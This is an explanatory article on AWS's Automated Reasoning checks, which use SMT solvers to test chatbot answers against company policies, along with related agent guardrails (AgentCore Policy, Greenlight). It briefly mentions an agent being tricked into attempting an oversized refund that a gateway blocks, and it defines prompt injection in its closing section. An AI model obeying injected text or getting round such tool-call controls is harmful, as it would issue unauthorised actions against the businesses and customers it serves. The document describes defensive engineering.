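# Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks: using formal logic to catch errors in language model answers

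## What Automated Reasoning checks are and where they came from

Automated Reasoning checks is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, for testing whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a set of written rules. A company supplies a source document, such as a refund or leave policy, and the service turns it into a policy model, a list of variables and the logical rules that connect them. Language models then translate each question and answer into those variables, and a logic program checks whether the answer follows from the rules. The feature is part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards in Amazon Bedrock, the AWS platform on which companies build applications with language models.

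Automated Reasoning checks target hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell a customer that they will get a refund when the airline's policy gives them no right to one. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS team's own paper on the checks, An, Bayless and colleagues use a similar example and point out that the airline risks legal exposure and the loss of its customers' trust. Companies therefore use guardrails, which screen what goes into a language model or what comes out of it. Bedrock already had guardrails that block topics, filter words and remove personal information, but these don't help much here because a wrong answer about refunds can stay on topic and contain no forbidden words.

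### What it means for an answer to follow from rules

Automated reasoning uses algorithms to derive or prove conclusions from stated premises by logic. It is as old as AI. Logic Theorist, a program from 1956, found new and shorter versions of some proofs in *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic, according to an article from the software company Kognitos. Unlike a language model, which produces likely text, an automated reasoning program produces only conclusions that must follow from its premises.

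AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks* uses an invented airline as its demonstration. A passenger whose name is misspelled on a ticket must email the correction within 24 hours of buying it. Suppose a passenger at the airport asks to submit the correction there. The answer "no" follows from the rules, because it must be true whenever the rules hold, and the answer "yes" contradicts them. Now suppose the passenger emailed the correction and the chatbot replies that it arrived in time. This reply is compatible with the rules but doesn't follow from them, because nobody has mentioned when the passenger bought the ticket.

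The service reports an answer as VALID if it follows from the rules, INVALID if it contradicts them, and SATISFIABLE if it is consistent with them but doesn't follow from them. A finding consists of a verdict and its supporting evidence. A SATISFIABLE answer can still be wrong. For example, if a chatbot promises a refund before it has the purchase date, the date may show that the customer doesn't qualify.

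How does a program establish that something follows? It looks for a counterexample, a case in which all the rules and all the stated facts hold and the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows. The program can also look for a case in which the claim is true. If there is none, the claim contradicts the rules, and if cases of both kinds exist, the claim is only compatible with them. (All this assumes that the rules and the stated facts can hold together in the first place. From a contradiction, anything follows.)

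The difficulty is the number of cases. Cook's essay on the launch, Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning*, gives the example of a rule system that fits into 500 bits, about as much information as a short text message. That already allows 2<sup>500</sup> combinations of true and false, more than all the world's computers could have tried one by one since the beginning of time. Programs called SAT solvers can still solve many such problems quickly. An SMT solver also handles numbers and categories, and decides whether logical formulas about them and true/false values can all hold at once. A refund policy needs this because its rules involve deadlines, amounts and ticket types.

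Solvers don't always succeed. Cook imagines a tax rule that sets the rate at 30% if every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and at 40% otherwise. The condition is Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when Cook wrote, so no solver could determine the rate. A solver could still prove that the rate is either 30% or 40%.

### Zelkova and the access policies

Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president and distinguished scientist, is the person most closely associated with this work at AWS. The introduction to Werner Vogels's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* credits Cook's team with a decade of proofs about Amazon's own infrastructure, covering the AWS authorization engine, cryptography and virtualization layer (the software that lets many customers share one physical machine). The checks were released during that decade. The project that most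 resembles them is Zelkova, which analyses customers' access permissions. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* in 2018. Cook is an author of that paper and of the later one on the checks.

AWS customers write access policies to control who may read or change their data. Each policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain requests. AWS refuses every request by default. A request succeeds if at least one "allow" statement covers it and no "deny" statement does.

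Zelkova turns such a policy into a formula about who is making a request, what they want to do, to which file and under what conditions. The formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. The customer's question takes the form of a second policy in the same language, the boundary policy, which allows only what the customer is willing to permit. Zelkova then has an SMT solver search for a request that the customer's policy allows and the boundary policy forbids. If there is none, the customer's policy stays within the boundary for all possible requests, including those that nobody thought of testing.

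Backes and colleagues illustrate this with a university course. Under a strict policy, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Under a loose policy, everybody may read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The solver confirms that the loose policy permits everything the strict one permits. The reverse is not true, because the loose policy also lets students open the class roster. Since "everybody" includes people outside the course, it also lets anyone on the internet read both the roster and the answers.

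A person reading the policy might have spotted that, but another of their examples is harder to catch. Two policies for a message queue look almost identical, but only one of them limits messages to an approved source. In the other, a prefix on the condition changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, it must be the approved one". A request that names no source satisfies this, so anyone can write to the queue. Checks that look for suspicious patterns in the text are liable to miss the difference, whereas a solver searches for requests that the policy allows and can find this one like any other.

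These problems are very hard in the worst case but turned out to be manageable in practice. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen policy questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS was running it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, the result is "unknown".

AWS built this into products that customers could use without knowing any logic. The console for S3, its file storage service, began using Zelkova to label each storage area as public or not public. Zelkova is also the basis of S3 Block Public Access, which prevents customers from accidentally making their storage public, according to the talk abstract *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*. One of Zelkova's conditions for deciding what counts as public is whether a policy allows access from more than a set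 number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*).

IAM Access Analyzer, a service for auditing permissions, went further by not requiring customers to write security properties formally, which few can do. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the service works out what access their existing policies permit and has them identify which of it they intended. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies* describes the engine, which condenses a complicated policy into a short list of statements about who has access to what.

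### From permissions to refund policies

Much of this carried over to Automated Reasoning checks, which translate rules into formulas, use a solver to reach a verdict, and explain it with a concrete case. The explanations are better developed than in 2018, when Zelkova returned an answer with no explanation and Backes and colleagues listed showing users the offending request as future work. When a claim is only SATISFIABLE, the checks return one scenario in which it is true and another in which it is false.

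Access policies are already written in a formal language, and AWS decides what each word of that language means, but a leave policy is written in English. Even for access policies, Cook told Vogels, people within Amazon had trouble agreeing on the details. Cook's essay gives the example of a benefit for employees whose contract is for at least 0.2 of full time, and of someone who reports spending "20% of my time at work", apart from some time off to look after a relative. Whether that person is eligible depends on whether the 20% describes their contract or the time they actually work, and no solver can settle that. A person or a program must first translate the sentence into logic. AWS uses language models for this, the same kind of system whose errors the checks are meant to catch.

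I think the central fact about the product is that the solver can reason flawlessly from a mistranslated rule and still return the wrong verdict on the customer's refund. With Zelkova, by contrast, a proof about the formula was for practical purposes a proof about the policy.

AWS announced the preview on 3 December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*. Customers had to request access, and the feature ran only in the Oregon region. In the airline demonstration, a user entered the false answer that passengers may change names at any time, even at the airport. The service marked the answer invalid, displayed the rule behind that result, and suggested that for the answer to be valid, the passenger would have to submit the change by email.

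The verdicts have become stricter since then. In the preview, a valid result could come with a list of unstated assumptions that the answer depended on. An and colleagues reserve VALID for claims that follow from the rules and the stated facts alone, so an answer that needs an extra assumption now counts as SATISFIABLE.

Amazon released the checks to all customers on 6 August 2025. Cook said the verification was "up to 99%" accurate. An and colleagues report that companies in education, finance and logistics have since adopted the checks.

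### From judging answers to blocking actions

AWS has since applied automated reasoning to agents, which are language models that can act through software tools, for example by issuing a refund. AWS released Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents, in preview in December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Policy works in the gateway between the agent and its tools, where it checks every request against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, before the tool runs. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, gives a sample rule that lets a particular user run the refund tool only for amounts below 500. If someone tricks the agent into attempting a refund of 5,000,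 the gateway blocks it, whatever the agent's prompt or memory contains.

A tool call is a structured request with named fields and values, so AgentCore Policy doesn't have to interpret English when it decides whether to allow one. A language model can draft the Cedar rule from a plain description, with formal analysis to support the drafting, as AWS explains on its security blog, but this happens when someone writes the rule, not for each request. In this respect AgentCore Policy is closer to Zelkova than to the checks. It also doesn't solve the original problem, because a limit on the refund tool doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a customer that a refund is due.

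AWS Greenlight, announced in preview on 1 December 2026, adds proof about the rules themselves. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a language model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds routes by which an agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before accepting a proposed rule, teams can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The finished policies go to the AgentCore gateway or to an agent sandbox called Strands Box, and the agent can reach only the tools and network destinations that a team has approved.

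Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), sees the advance over AgentCore Policy as the solver's ability to consider the possible orders in which an agent might call its tools and look for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. AgentCore has been moving in the same direction, and AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces its rules about sequences of actions.

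The launch coverage does not make clear how Greenlight relates to Automated Reasoning checks or whether the two share any machinery. In both products, a language model drafts rules from company documents and automated reasoning takes over from there. Pogorelec names IAM Access Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access as AWS's earlier uses of automated reasoning but does not mention the checks. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that AWS had not put automated reasoning into any customer service until the day before. That can't be right, because S3 customers were seeing Zelkova's results in 2018 and the checks had been on general release for more than a year.

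AWS makes large claims for Greenlight. Shawn Bice, its vice president of AI services, gave the example of an airline with 100,000 rebookings a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 travellers. According to Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds. Dickson's reading of the documentation suggests some caution about the word "proved", because the analysis assumes that each tool accurately reports what it did. The proof therefore doesn't cover a faulty identity check that returns "verified". A solver can also show that a rulebook is internally consistent without showing that it is the right rulebook.

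## How a policy document becomes logical rules

A customer starts by uploading a PDF or pasting in text, and can add instructions about what the chatbot is for and what people will ask it. According to An and colleagues, the service then cuts the document into spans, because language models reason less reliably over long texts full of irrelevant material. A language model goes through each span, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes the types, variables and rules they need. The model has access to its earlier declarations within the span, which helps it avoid duplicates.

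Some of this output is malformed, for instance because a bracket is missing. The service sends the faulty lines back to the model with the reason each one failed, and the model tries again. This loop catches syntax errors, but it doesn't catch a wrong number in a rule whose syntax is valid.

Since the model works on one span at a time, the same idea can end up with two names, such as `tenureMonths` in one span and `monthsOfService` in another. To merge these, the service represents each variable's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and clusters variables whose embeddings are similar. Each cluster becomes a single variable. If two variables share a name but fall into different clusters, the service renames them. It then rewrites the rules to use the merged variables, combines the rules into one set and removes exact duplicates. Some near-duplicates remain, and AWS's *Create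 your Automated Reasoning policy* tells customers to look for them before testing.

### Reading a rule

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example of a finished rule:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic that puts each operator in front of the things it applies to. `(> tenureMonths 12)` means that `tenureMonths` is greater than 12, and the arrow `=>` means "if, then". The whole rule means that if an employee is full-time and has worked at the company for more than 12 months, they are eligible for parental leave.

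The solver treats `tenureMonths` as a whole number and would reason the same way if the variable were called `x`. The variable's description connects it to months of employment, and the language models read that description when they translate a question. If the description is just "How long the employee has worked", the models may record `tenureMonths = 2` for an employee who writes that they have worked at the company for 2 years, and the solver will treat them as having joined two months ago. A good description specifies that the variable counts complete months and that 2 years means 24 months. Percentages have the same problem, since "5%" can become 5 or 0.05. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

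A rule can also differ from the English in ways that are easy to overlook. A sentence that AWS gives as an example of clear writing makes full-time employees eligible if they have "at least 12 months of continuous service". Someone with exactly 12 months qualifies under that sentence but not under the rule above, which requires more than 12. AWS doesn't present the rule as a translation of the sentence, but an extraction error could easily be this small.

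A bigger difference concerns everyone the rule leaves out. Most people would take the sentence to mean that a newcomer is not eligible, but the rule has no such consequence. It settles the matter for full-time employees with more than 12 months and leaves it open for all others. If a chatbot promises parental leave to someone who has been there for three months, the verdict is therefore SATISFIABLE and not INVALID. Ruling that promise out takes a second rule, which AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives as a typical repair:

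`(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12)) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`

Part-time employees would need yet another.

### What the logic leaves hard

A policy model can contain true/false values, whole numbers, decimals and categories with a fixed list of options. Rules can combine these with arithmetic, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and "if, then". They can't contain quantifiers, which express "for every" and "there is". An and colleagues chose this restriction because people write policy documents for other people and rarely need complex quantification in them. In effect, a policy model describes one employee or one booking at a time. A rule that every passenger on a booking must hold a visa would need a single true/false variable covering all the passengers, and a language model would have to decide whether that variable is true.

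Exceptions are a more common problem. Policies often state a general rule first and list exceptions later, and readers understand that the exceptions override the rule. Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, builds in this pattern. SMT-LIB rules all apply at once and none takes priority, so each exception has to go into the condition of the rule it limits, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* explains. If employees on probation can't take parental leave, the parental-leave rule needs `(not isOnProbation)` among its conditions. This is hard to get right when the exception is in a distant section, which the model may have processed as a separate span.

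An and colleagues also say that numerical tables, cross-references, implicit assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits are hard to formalize without human help. One of their examples is itself ambiguous. An invented park lets visitors use credit for up to half of their "final admission", which could mean the fee before or after tax. The extracted rule applies the limit to the fee before tax, and nobody will notice that choice unless they compare the rule with the original sentence.

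Some sentences, such as "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis," contain no rule to extract. For long or wordy documents, AWS recommends having a language model rewrite the text as if-then rules before uploading it. This improves the extraction but adds another translation step that can introduce errors. AWS warns that the model may invent rules or drop important exceptions.

### How long a document can be

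To see how extraction scales, An and colleagues ran it on a real 274-page document with about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per page. The resulting policy model had 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and these counts grew smoothly with the length of the text. The test measured the size of the policy model, not whether its rules were right. Customers couldn't use a policy model that large, because AWS's *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinition* sets the maximum at 1,500 rules, 600 variables and 150 types. The test result is within the limit for rules but has more than three times the permitted variables and four times the permitted types.

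AWS has published two different limits on the length of the source document. At the launch in August 2025, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) gave a limit of 122,880 tokens in a single build, or up to 100 pages. The current limit in AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* is 5 MB and 50,000 characters, and images and tables count towards it. At roughly four characters per token, 50,000 characters is about 12,500 tokens, a tenth of the launch figure. Customers with longer documents have to split them and merge the sections into one policy model.

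AWS advises starting small in any case, on the grounds that 10 well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones.

### Checking the rules against the document

Suppose the extraction has turned 12 months into 24 in the parental-leave rule. Which of the service's tools would reveal it?

The linter checks the policy model for structural faults: rules that contradict each other, variables that no rule uses, and groups of rules that have no variables in common. It would not catch a wrong number, because a rule with 24 in it is as consistent as a rule with 12. It does not compare the rules with the source document, so a clean result shows only that the model has none of these faults.

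A reader who knows the policy would find an error in the rules by reading them. For people who can't read SMT-LIB, the service uses fixed "if, then" templates to show each rule in structured English. An and colleagues chose templates over a language model because a model might hallucinate. They regard a careful review of every rule as a strong guarantee of correctness, but one that is hard to achieve when many rules interact in intricate ways. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced some help for reviewers in February 2026, in the form of references from each rule and variable to the source document.

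In a scenario, the solver finds a combination of values that the rules permit, and a person judges whether it could really happen. With the faulty rule, the solver might produce a full-time employee who has 18 months of service and is not eligible for leave. Someone who knows the policy would reject this and explain why, and the service would propose a change to the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of an employee who is eligible after only three months, which the single if-then rule does not rule out. Because the solver builds scenarios from the rules, without translating any English, a wrong scenario points to a fault in the rules.

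In a question-and-answer test, the customer supplies a question, an answer and the expected verdict. These tests check the whole process, including the translation. In one of AWS's examples, an employee with two years of full-time service asks about parental leave, the chatbot says yes, and the expected verdict is VALID. The faulty rule would fail this test, since 24 is not more than 24. A correct rule would also fail if the translation had recorded the two years as 2 months, so AWS tells customers to look at the translation first. Customers can save their tests and rerun them after every change. The service can also draft tests from the source document (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025)).

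Scenarios and question-and-answer tests can expose a rule that misstates the document, but only in cases reviewed by someone who knows the right answer.

The fidelity report makes the comparison automatically. It breaks the document into single statements and links each rule to the statements that support it. It also gives two scores between 0 and 1. The coverage score indicates how much of the document the policy model represents, and the accuracy score indicates how faithfully the rules match it. The extraction may have missed any statement that has no rule, and a rule linked to no statement may be an inference that the document doesn't support. In the example, the rule's accuracy score should be low, and its link would lead a reader to the sentence containing 12. The score is not a proof, because no solver can determine whether a formula captures the meaning of an English sentence.

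In June 2026 AWS added two workflows that propose repairs (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026)). One revises the rules until they pass the customer's tests, using the source document as a guide. The other clears up ambiguity by rewriting variable descriptions and merging overlapping variables. The customer must approve every change, and AWS doesn't guarantee that a proposal will fix the failing test or leave the other tests intact.

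AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* demonstrates the first workflow on a policy model that wrongly approves parental leave for a part-time employee with eight months of service. The approval rests on a single rule, which grants leave to anyone with at least six months of service. The workflow deletes that rule and adds one that makes part-time employees ineligible, and all four tests then pass. However, unless another rule grants leave to full-time employees, the policy model can no longer prove that anyone is eligible.

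AWS warns that refining a policy model to pass tests can make a rule diverge from the source document, and recommends comparing fidelity reports before and after. It also advises customers to trust the test results over the list of changes. That advice seems poor here, because the problem is visible in the list of changes even though all the tests pass.

### The airline refund study

An and colleagues tried this kind of vetting on Ryanair's refund policy. They left one extracted policy model unchanged and had people revise another with the tools. They then ran both on 62 tests made up of sentences from the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people. They determined the correct verdicts by hand.

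Some of the problems were in the document itself. It covers a death before the day of travel but is unclear about a death on the day. It also offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Only someone who knows what the airline intended can resolve these ambiguities.

Other problems came from the extraction. Early in the document, a broad statement rules out a refund if the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel. A later passage lists special circumstances in which such passengers can get one after all. The extraction produced these two rules:

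`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

The two rules conflict when a passenger is denied boarding and the flight leaves without them. The first rule makes the passenger ineligible for a refund, and the second makes them eligible. In a test where the answer was that this passenger could have a refund, the service displayed both rules and returned IMPOSSIBLE, which means that the stated facts can't all be true under the rules. Adding the exception to the first rule's conditions fixes the conflict.

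The contradiction helped the reviewers find a rule that misstated the document. It arose only because the extraction had also picked up the exception. If the extraction had missed the exception, the rules would have been consistent, and the check would have returned VALID for an answer denying this passenger a refund.

The revision took several person-hours. Of the 44 correct answers in the tests, the unvetted policy model approved 11 and the vetted one 20. Of the 18 answers that should not have been approved, the unvetted model approved 2 and the vetted one none. (The paper gives the unvetted model's false positive rate as 8.7%, but 2 out of 18 is 11%.)

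This comparison is weak evidence, but it is the paper's only one of results before and after vetting, because the main benchmark used unvetted policy models. Only about a third of the tests were held out, and the reviewers ran some of the others while revising the rules. An and colleagues don't report the held-out results separately. The sample is also small. Even if all the tests had been held out, zero false approvals in 18 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 15%. Correct approvals improved more, but the vetted policy model still did not return VALID for 24 of the 44 correct answers.

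## How an answer is translated, checked and revised

Once the service has a policy model, it can check answers against that model. An and colleagues trace one example through the system, set in their invented park. A visitor writes that they are a senior, want to come in the low season and have $35.40 to spend, and asks whether they can visit. The chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough.

Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season price is 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount comes with a flat processing fee of $10. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. Visitors can also pay up to half of their admission with credits, which they buy in packs of five. A credit costs $0.60 and is worth $1 towards admission, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.

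| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 on credits and $23.125 in cash) |
| After 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the visitor is 35 cents short, and with 15 credits they get in with 6 cents left over. No other number of credits works, because 5 or 10 credits would leave the total above $37 and 20 would cover more than half of the fee. The chatbot's answer is consistent with the rules but doesn't follow from them, so the verdict is SATISFIABLE.

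An and colleagues gave the same question and answer to two of Anthropic's language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models judged the answer valid. They calculated the $35.75 correctly but dismissed credits because of the lower discount, without working out the total. A newer model might well calculate that total.

A person who did the sum would probably call the chatbot's answer wrong, since the visitor can get in. The verdict is milder because a policy model has no quantifiers. The visitor is asking whether there is some way to pay, but the model describes a single visit with a particular number of credits. Since the visitor hasn't mentioned credits, the solver may pick any number the rules allow, and the claim is true for some numbers and false for others.

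### Three independent translations

Before the solver can do any of this, language models have to turn the conversation into a premise P and a claim C:

`P: (and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))`

`C: (not isEntryAllowed)`

Together these form the statement "if P, then C", which the service checks against the rules. Premises can come from the answer as well as the question. AWS gives the examples of a fact the user states and a condition the answer depends on.

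Because a language model can get this wrong, the service has several models translate the same text independently. An and colleagues use three. Comparing the translations as text wouldn't work, since `(> tenureMonths 12)` and `(not (<= tenureMonths 12))` look different and mean the same thing. An SMT solver therefore compares their meanings. Each pair of P and C gets a confidence score, which is the share of translations T that meet two conditions:

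T ⊨ (P ⇒ C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not". So a translation supports the pair if it entails "if P, then C" and doesn't contradict P. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so without the second condition, a translation that ruled out P would support any claim about P.

In the park example, all three translations are the same, so the score is 3/3. If one model's translation had instead contained the conclusion that the visitor can enter, there would be two competing pairs, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The default confidence threshold in the paper is 3/3, so neither pair would get a verdict. Customers can choose any threshold from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*. But with three translations, the only possible scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so a threshold of 0.7 has the same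 effect as a threshold of 1. A stricter threshold reduces false approvals but also withholds VALID from more correct answers.

Translations can support each other without being identical. Suppose one model omits the season and writes "if a senior has $35.40, they can't enter". That covers every season, so it entails the low-season version, which still scores 3/3. The version without a season scores 1/3, because the other two translations imply nothing about the high season. The service then gives a verdict on the low-season version and adds a finding that the translation is ambiguous.

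### From translation to verdict

For each claim that passes the threshold, the solver tests P and C against the policy model M. The symbol ∧ means "and".

| Verdict | Test | Evidence that comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| IMPOSSIBLE | M ⊨ ¬P: the rules rule out the premise | The conflicting rules |
| INVALID | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C: the claim must be false | The rules that the claim contradicts |
| VALID | M ∧ P ⊨ C: the claim must be true | The rules that prove the claim |
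| SATISFIABLE | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | A case where the claim is true and a case where it is false |

The test for IMPOSSIBLE has to come first. If P contradicts the rules M, the two together entail everything, so a claim and its opposite would both pass the test for VALID. Such a contradiction arises if a user describes themselves as both full-time and part-time, or if the rules contradict each other. In the second case, every translated claim comes back as IMPOSSIBLE.

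The solver returns one case in which the park visitor has 15 credits and gets in, and another in which the visitor has no credits and doesn't get in. Comparing the two shows that the chatbot left out the need for credits.

A claim can also be VALID without being informative. For example, "You either qualify or you don't" follows from any set of rules. The service attaches a warning to premises and claims that are always true or always false, whatever the rules are.

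Three other results mean the service reached no verdict. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the translations disagree too much, for example because a user asks "Can they take leave?" without saying who "they" are. The finding includes two of the competing translations and a case that fits only one of them. NO_TRANSLATIONS means the policy model has no variables for some or all of the text, as when someone asks an HR chatbot about the weather. TOO_COMPLEX means the text is too long or the reasoning too hard to process, as can happen with exponents or an answer that makes hundreds of connected claims.

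An answer with several claims gets several findings, and its overall result is the worst of them. AWS ranks the finding types, from worst to best, as TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. NO_TRANSLATIONS is missing from this ranking, so an application that reads only the overall result could miss that part of an answer went unchecked.

### What the proof covers

A VALID verdict comes with a proof that C follows from M and P. This step is sound, and a customer can confirm it by running the returned rules through a different theorem prover. The proof doesn't show that M accurately represents the source document or that P and C accurately represent the conversation.

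In the park example, the verdict depends on M. The policy taxes the "final expense", which An and colleagues take to mean what the visitor spends, including the cost of the credits. If it meant the full fee of $38.125, the tax would be $3.81 and the visit would cost $35.94 with 15 credits. The visitor could not afford that, so the chatbot's answer would be VALID.

The proof also assumes that P is true. One of the paper's examples of a VALID answer is "You qualify for parental leave since you've worked here for 18 months", under a policy that requires at least one year. The check confirms that 18 months is long enough. It doesn't look up the employee's hire date, so the verdict would be the same if the chatbot had invented the 18 months.

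Finally, the proof covers only what the variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check might return VALID. AWS expects that the finding would probably list "fake doctor's note" among the untranslated premises. An application would have to check that list before trusting the verdict, and AWS tells customers to treat untranslated text as a warning.

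### When the models make the same mistake

The confidence score is the only safeguard that checks each translation as it happens, and it measures how closely the translating models agree. These models all use the same variable descriptions, so a bad description can cause the same error in all of them. If the description of `tenureMonths` doesn't mention months, all three models might record 18 for an employee with 18 weeks of service. The confidence score would then be 1, and the solver would prove that a full-time employee with four months of service is eligible for parental leave.

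Other errors are harder to notice because they leave the verdict unchanged. If the models translate two years of service as 20 months, the verdict under a 12-month rule is still correctly VALID, so a test that checks only the verdict passes. The same mistake would produce a wrong verdict under a rule that requires 22 months.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues studied errors of this kind in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). Four of the researchers also worked on the AWS paper about the checks. The team collected 950 SMT-LIB translations of 197 problems and compared each with a reference translation. In 260 cases, the solver returned the same verdict for both translations even though they were not logically equivalent.

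They then tested how well different methods could pick out these 260. They measured the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The solver's verdict also scores exactly 0.5, because it is by construction the same for correct and wrong translations. Agreement among five attempts scored 0.863, and a language model they had trained to compare a translation with the original text scored 0.961.

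Agreement is therefore useful but misses many errors. The exact figure may not apply to AWS's checks, which compare translations by different models. Some of the 260 are also debatable. When three language models reviewed 70 translations of this kind, a majority of the panel found fault with only about half of them. In some cases the reference translation had left out a condition that was in the text.

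Research on translating laws has run into the same problem. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had language models translate 227 rules from two Texas codes into logic, back into English and into logic again. An SMT solver then checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. When they weren't, the English version had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original rule, as measured by a separate language model. But both versions can contain the same misreading, so Amrollahi and colleagues treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. Singh and colleagues got a much worse result for this kind of round trip, which scored 0.578 on a set of 488 translations, barely better than guessing.

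### Rewriting the answer

When an answer isn't VALID, the application can pass the finding to a language model, have it rewrite the answer, and check the new version. AWS advises customers never to show users an INVALID answer. If the answer is SATISFIABLE, the application can also ask the user for the missing information or show the answer with a caveat.

In the park example, the two cases from the solver would suggest to the model that the answer depends on credits. The model could then write "Yes, if you buy 15 credits" or "No, if you don't use credits". Both answers follow from the rules and should be VALID, but a visitor who gets the second one may stay at home.

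An and colleagues tried the loop on customer-facing policies from six businesses, using policy models that people had vetted. The share of VALID answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Most of the gain came from SATISFIABLE answers, which often lack only a condition. The chance of success depended heavily on the starting result:

| Starting result | Became VALID within five rounds | Average rounds needed by those that did |
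|---|---|---|
| INVALID | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| SATISFIABLE | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| IMPOSSIBLE | 0% | none did |

The zero for IMPOSSIBLE makes sense because rewriting an answer can't remove a contradiction from the question or the rules. An and colleagues found it more effective to revise the policy model for ambiguous and untranslated answers, since the model may lack a variable or have two that overlap.

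The gains were much smaller on the main benchmark, where the share of VALID answers rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and to 23.6% after ten. The benchmark's unvetted policy models probably explain part of the difference.

In both experiments, the checks decided which answers counted as VALID, so the increase doesn't establish that the answers improved by the same amount. A lenient checker would also score high on this measure. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the answers in the same kind of loop, its approval rate rose from 42% to 94.6% after one round. Repeated attempts also give a wrong answer more chances to pass because of a bad translation.

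An and colleagues had other judges assess the final benchmark answers. One judge, which combined three language model calls, rejected more than 40% of the answers that the checks had approved. The paper reports this result as a soundness of 89.9%. That figure looks better because it counts the disputed approvals as a share of all answers, and the checks had approved fewer than a quarter of those. Another judge, which used prompts from FACTS Grounding, rejected about a quarter of the approved answers. The three-call judge also rejects most of the benchmark's correct answers, so its rejections are weaker evidence against the checks than the 40% figure suggests.

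Human annotators had marked 14 questions as unanswerable from the source text. After the revisions, the checks approved an answer to one of them. The three-call judge, in its own revision loop, approved answers to nine, and the other three methods approved answers to all 14. The sample is small, but the result suggests that revision is less likely to get an unsupported answer past the checks than past a language model judge.

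### Limits in use

The checks return findings and, unlike AWS Greenlight, don't block anything. The customer's application must then show the answer, rewrite it, ask the user a question or fall back on a standard reply. A guardrail can use at most two policy models.

The service needs the complete response, so a chatbot can't display a checked answer word by word while writing it. The service supports only US English and plain text. If part of a submission is encoded, for example in Base64, the service may fail to evaluate even the readable parts.

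The checks evaluate whatever text they receive and don't protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes a language model ignore its instructions. AWS recommends combining them with Bedrock's content filters. The checks also can't tell whether an answer is off-topic, because they ignore text unrelated to the policy.

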